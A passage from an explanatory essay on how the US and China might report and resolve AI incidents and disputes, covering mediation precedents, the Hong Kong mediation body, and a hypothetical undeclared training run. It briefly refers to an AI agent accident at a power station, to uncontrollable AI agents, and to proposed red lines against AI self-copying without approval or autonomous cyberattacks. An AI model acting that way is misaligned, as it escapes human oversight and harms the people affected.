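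Washington might not know about the accident in time to call. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. China has wide power over its companies but splits AI supervision among several agencies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its big AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

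A neutral inquiry could help after an accident, and there is a precedent from 1904. That October, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Several fishermen died or were injured, and Britain and Russia came close to war. With French encouragement, the two countries agreed to a commission of inquiry, as provided for in the 1899 Hague Convention. Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary, heard the evidence in Paris. In February 1905 they reported that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid about £66,000 in compensation.

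Both governments had consented to that inquiry, and Russia could let its officers testify without giving away much about its navy. The power station case would be harder because investigators would want the agents' logs and probably access to the model itself, which the company and the American government would both have to allow. Trump's remark about not opening up American AI suggests they would refuse. The two countries could make agreement easier by deciding in advance which records investigators may see and who may sit on the inquiry.

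### Experts talking without their governments

Scientists and scholars began meeting before the present government dialogue started. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Western and Chinese scientists together since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.

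The governments have since taken up some of the same subjects. Bessent has said the official dialogue could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to groups outside government, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. This doesn't prove the scientists persuaded anyone, because officials could easily have thought of these dangers themselves, but the scientists' meetings did show that experts from both countries could agree on a list of dangers.

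Brookings and the Tsinghua centre where Sun works have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, which has included work on a shared glossary. The incident channel needs such a glossary. In comments to the news agency AFP, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash.

Experts can try out an idea that would be risky for an official to propose, because their governments can disown it afterwards. For the same reason, they cannot promise anything on a government's behalf. They also need some consent from both governments, since either can refuse visas or tell its scientists to stay home.

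### The mediation organisation in Hong Kong

China has created an international body specifically for mediation. On 30 May 2025, 33 states signed a convention in Hong Kong to establish the International Organization for Mediation. The signatories included Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia, Belarus and Cuba, but none of the G7 countries. The convention took effect that August, and the organisation opened in October.

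The organisation can mediate disputes between states, between a state and a foreign company or citizen, and between private parties in international business. The parties must consent in each case, so joining gives a state less power over an unwilling neighbour than Timor-Leste had over Australia.

The United States would be very unlikely to regard the organisation as neutral in a dispute with China. China proposed the organisation and hosts it. Its first secretary-general, Teresa Cheng, is a former justice secretary of Hong Kong whom the United States sanctioned in 2020 over the crackdown there. Even if Cheng and the organisation's mediators were perfectly fair, American officials would have to tell them in confidence how much Washington was willing to concede.

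A mediator does not always have to be neutral. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a biased one can be more believable. Suppose a mediator who cares only about peace warns Beijing that Washington will cut off more chips unless China gives way. Beijing may suspect the mediator of exaggerating, because a concession from either side would bring peace. Beijing has more reason to believe the same warning from a friend of China, who would not want it to concede needlessly. Algeria was useful as a mediator in 1980 partly because Iran's revolutionaries trusted it.

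Kydd's argument explains why Beijing might listen to a mediator who leans towards China, but not why Washington would share secrets with one. Article 8 of the Hague Conventions offers a possible solution, although governments have hardly used it. Each side chooses a state to act for it, and those two states negotiate with each other for up to 30 days while the rivals stop discussing the dispute directly. The United States might choose Japan, for example, and China might choose Pakistan.

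The UN Secretary-General is another possible mediator, but China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and the American government does not. Switzerland has hosted US-China AI talks, and a host can become a mediator if both sides come to trust it.

The dispute between the United States and China over distillation, the practice of copying the output of another company's AI models, would suit a mediator fairly well. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and China called the charge groundless. The two sides could argue about what counts as copying, and about compensation, without exposing military secrets. A mediator could also deal directly with the companies, if they were willing, although the American companies would probably insist on meeting somewhere other than Hong Kong.

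### An invented dispute over a secret training run

In a hypothetical dispute, states A and B have promised each other to declare every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A accuses B of an undeclared run at a site with 100,000 chips, based on satellite images and a tip from an engineer who worked there. B says it uses the site only to answer customers' questions, calls the accusation a lie and refuses to discuss it. This section uses the example to apply rules and cases from other disputes to AI.

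If a third country, C, offers to mediate and A accepts but B declines, C can still ask A what it would settle for. A may publicly demand a full inspection but privately care mostly about whether the run has ended and whether B will declare the next one.

C can also go through A's evidence. The images show only that the site is large enough for the run. The engineer's tip is better evidence, but the engineer might go to prison if B saw it. C could help A replace its demand with a question that B can answer more easily, such as which customers rented the chips in March. A might add that it will impose no new chip restrictions for 60 days while it waits.

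C can deliver this offer even though B has not agreed to mediation. B may read it and may reply to C while still refusing to speak to A, as Iran did through Algeria. But C would be foolish to announce that B had cheated, because it has heard only A's side and B would have no reason to confide in it afterwards.

**With a clause signed in advance.** If A and B had both accepted conciliation on the model of Annex V of the Law of the Sea Convention, A could start it alone. The deadlines in that annex would give B a good deal of time:

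- B has 21 days to name its two conciliators.
- If it names nobody, A has a week to ask the UN Secretary-General to fill the places.
- The Secretary-General has 30 days to do so.
- The four conciliators have another 30 days to choose a chair.

B's silence could therefore delay the commission for 88 days, long enough for the site to complete three runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at about 29 days each. The commission would then have a year to report. An AI clause would need a list of conciliators chosen in advance and deadlines measured in days.

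Once it existed, the commission could rule on whether the clause covered the dispute, even if B insisted that the site was military and outside the agreement. It could hear the engineer in private, hire its own experts, and ask chip makers and cloud companies in other countries for their records. It could then publish its view of the facts and recommend, say, a visit by inspectors from a country both sides trusted.

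The commission could also find that A's evidence was weak. This gives an innocent B a reason to attend, since otherwise the conciliators will hear only A's explanation of the images. If B stays away, the conciliators may be as short of evidence as the world court was over Eastern Carelia. They might be able to say only that the site could have carried out the run and that B had not explained how it used the chips.

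Without B's consent, neither C nor the commission could enter the data centre, read its logs, question its engineers or halt a run in progress. B could also reject whatever they proposed. If B had never signed a conciliation clause, A could not start the commission and would have only C's help, its own satellites and whatever pressure it could put on B.

B might refuse to talk even if it has committed no breach, because any answer would reveal something about its military. A mediator can sometimes overcome this objection by narrowing the question, or by asking A to answer the same question about one of its own sites. Both sides could answer without admitting a breach, just as Australia and Timor-Leste signed a boundary treaty without giving up their legal arguments.

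A dishonest B might agree to talk in order to gain time. If it needed three more weeks to finish its training run, it could accept C's offer, spend two weeks discussing the agenda and ask for a third to consult its ministers. Accepting mediation would not oblige it to stop the run. A could make a pause a condition of the talks, but C could confirm the pause only if B let inspectors in.
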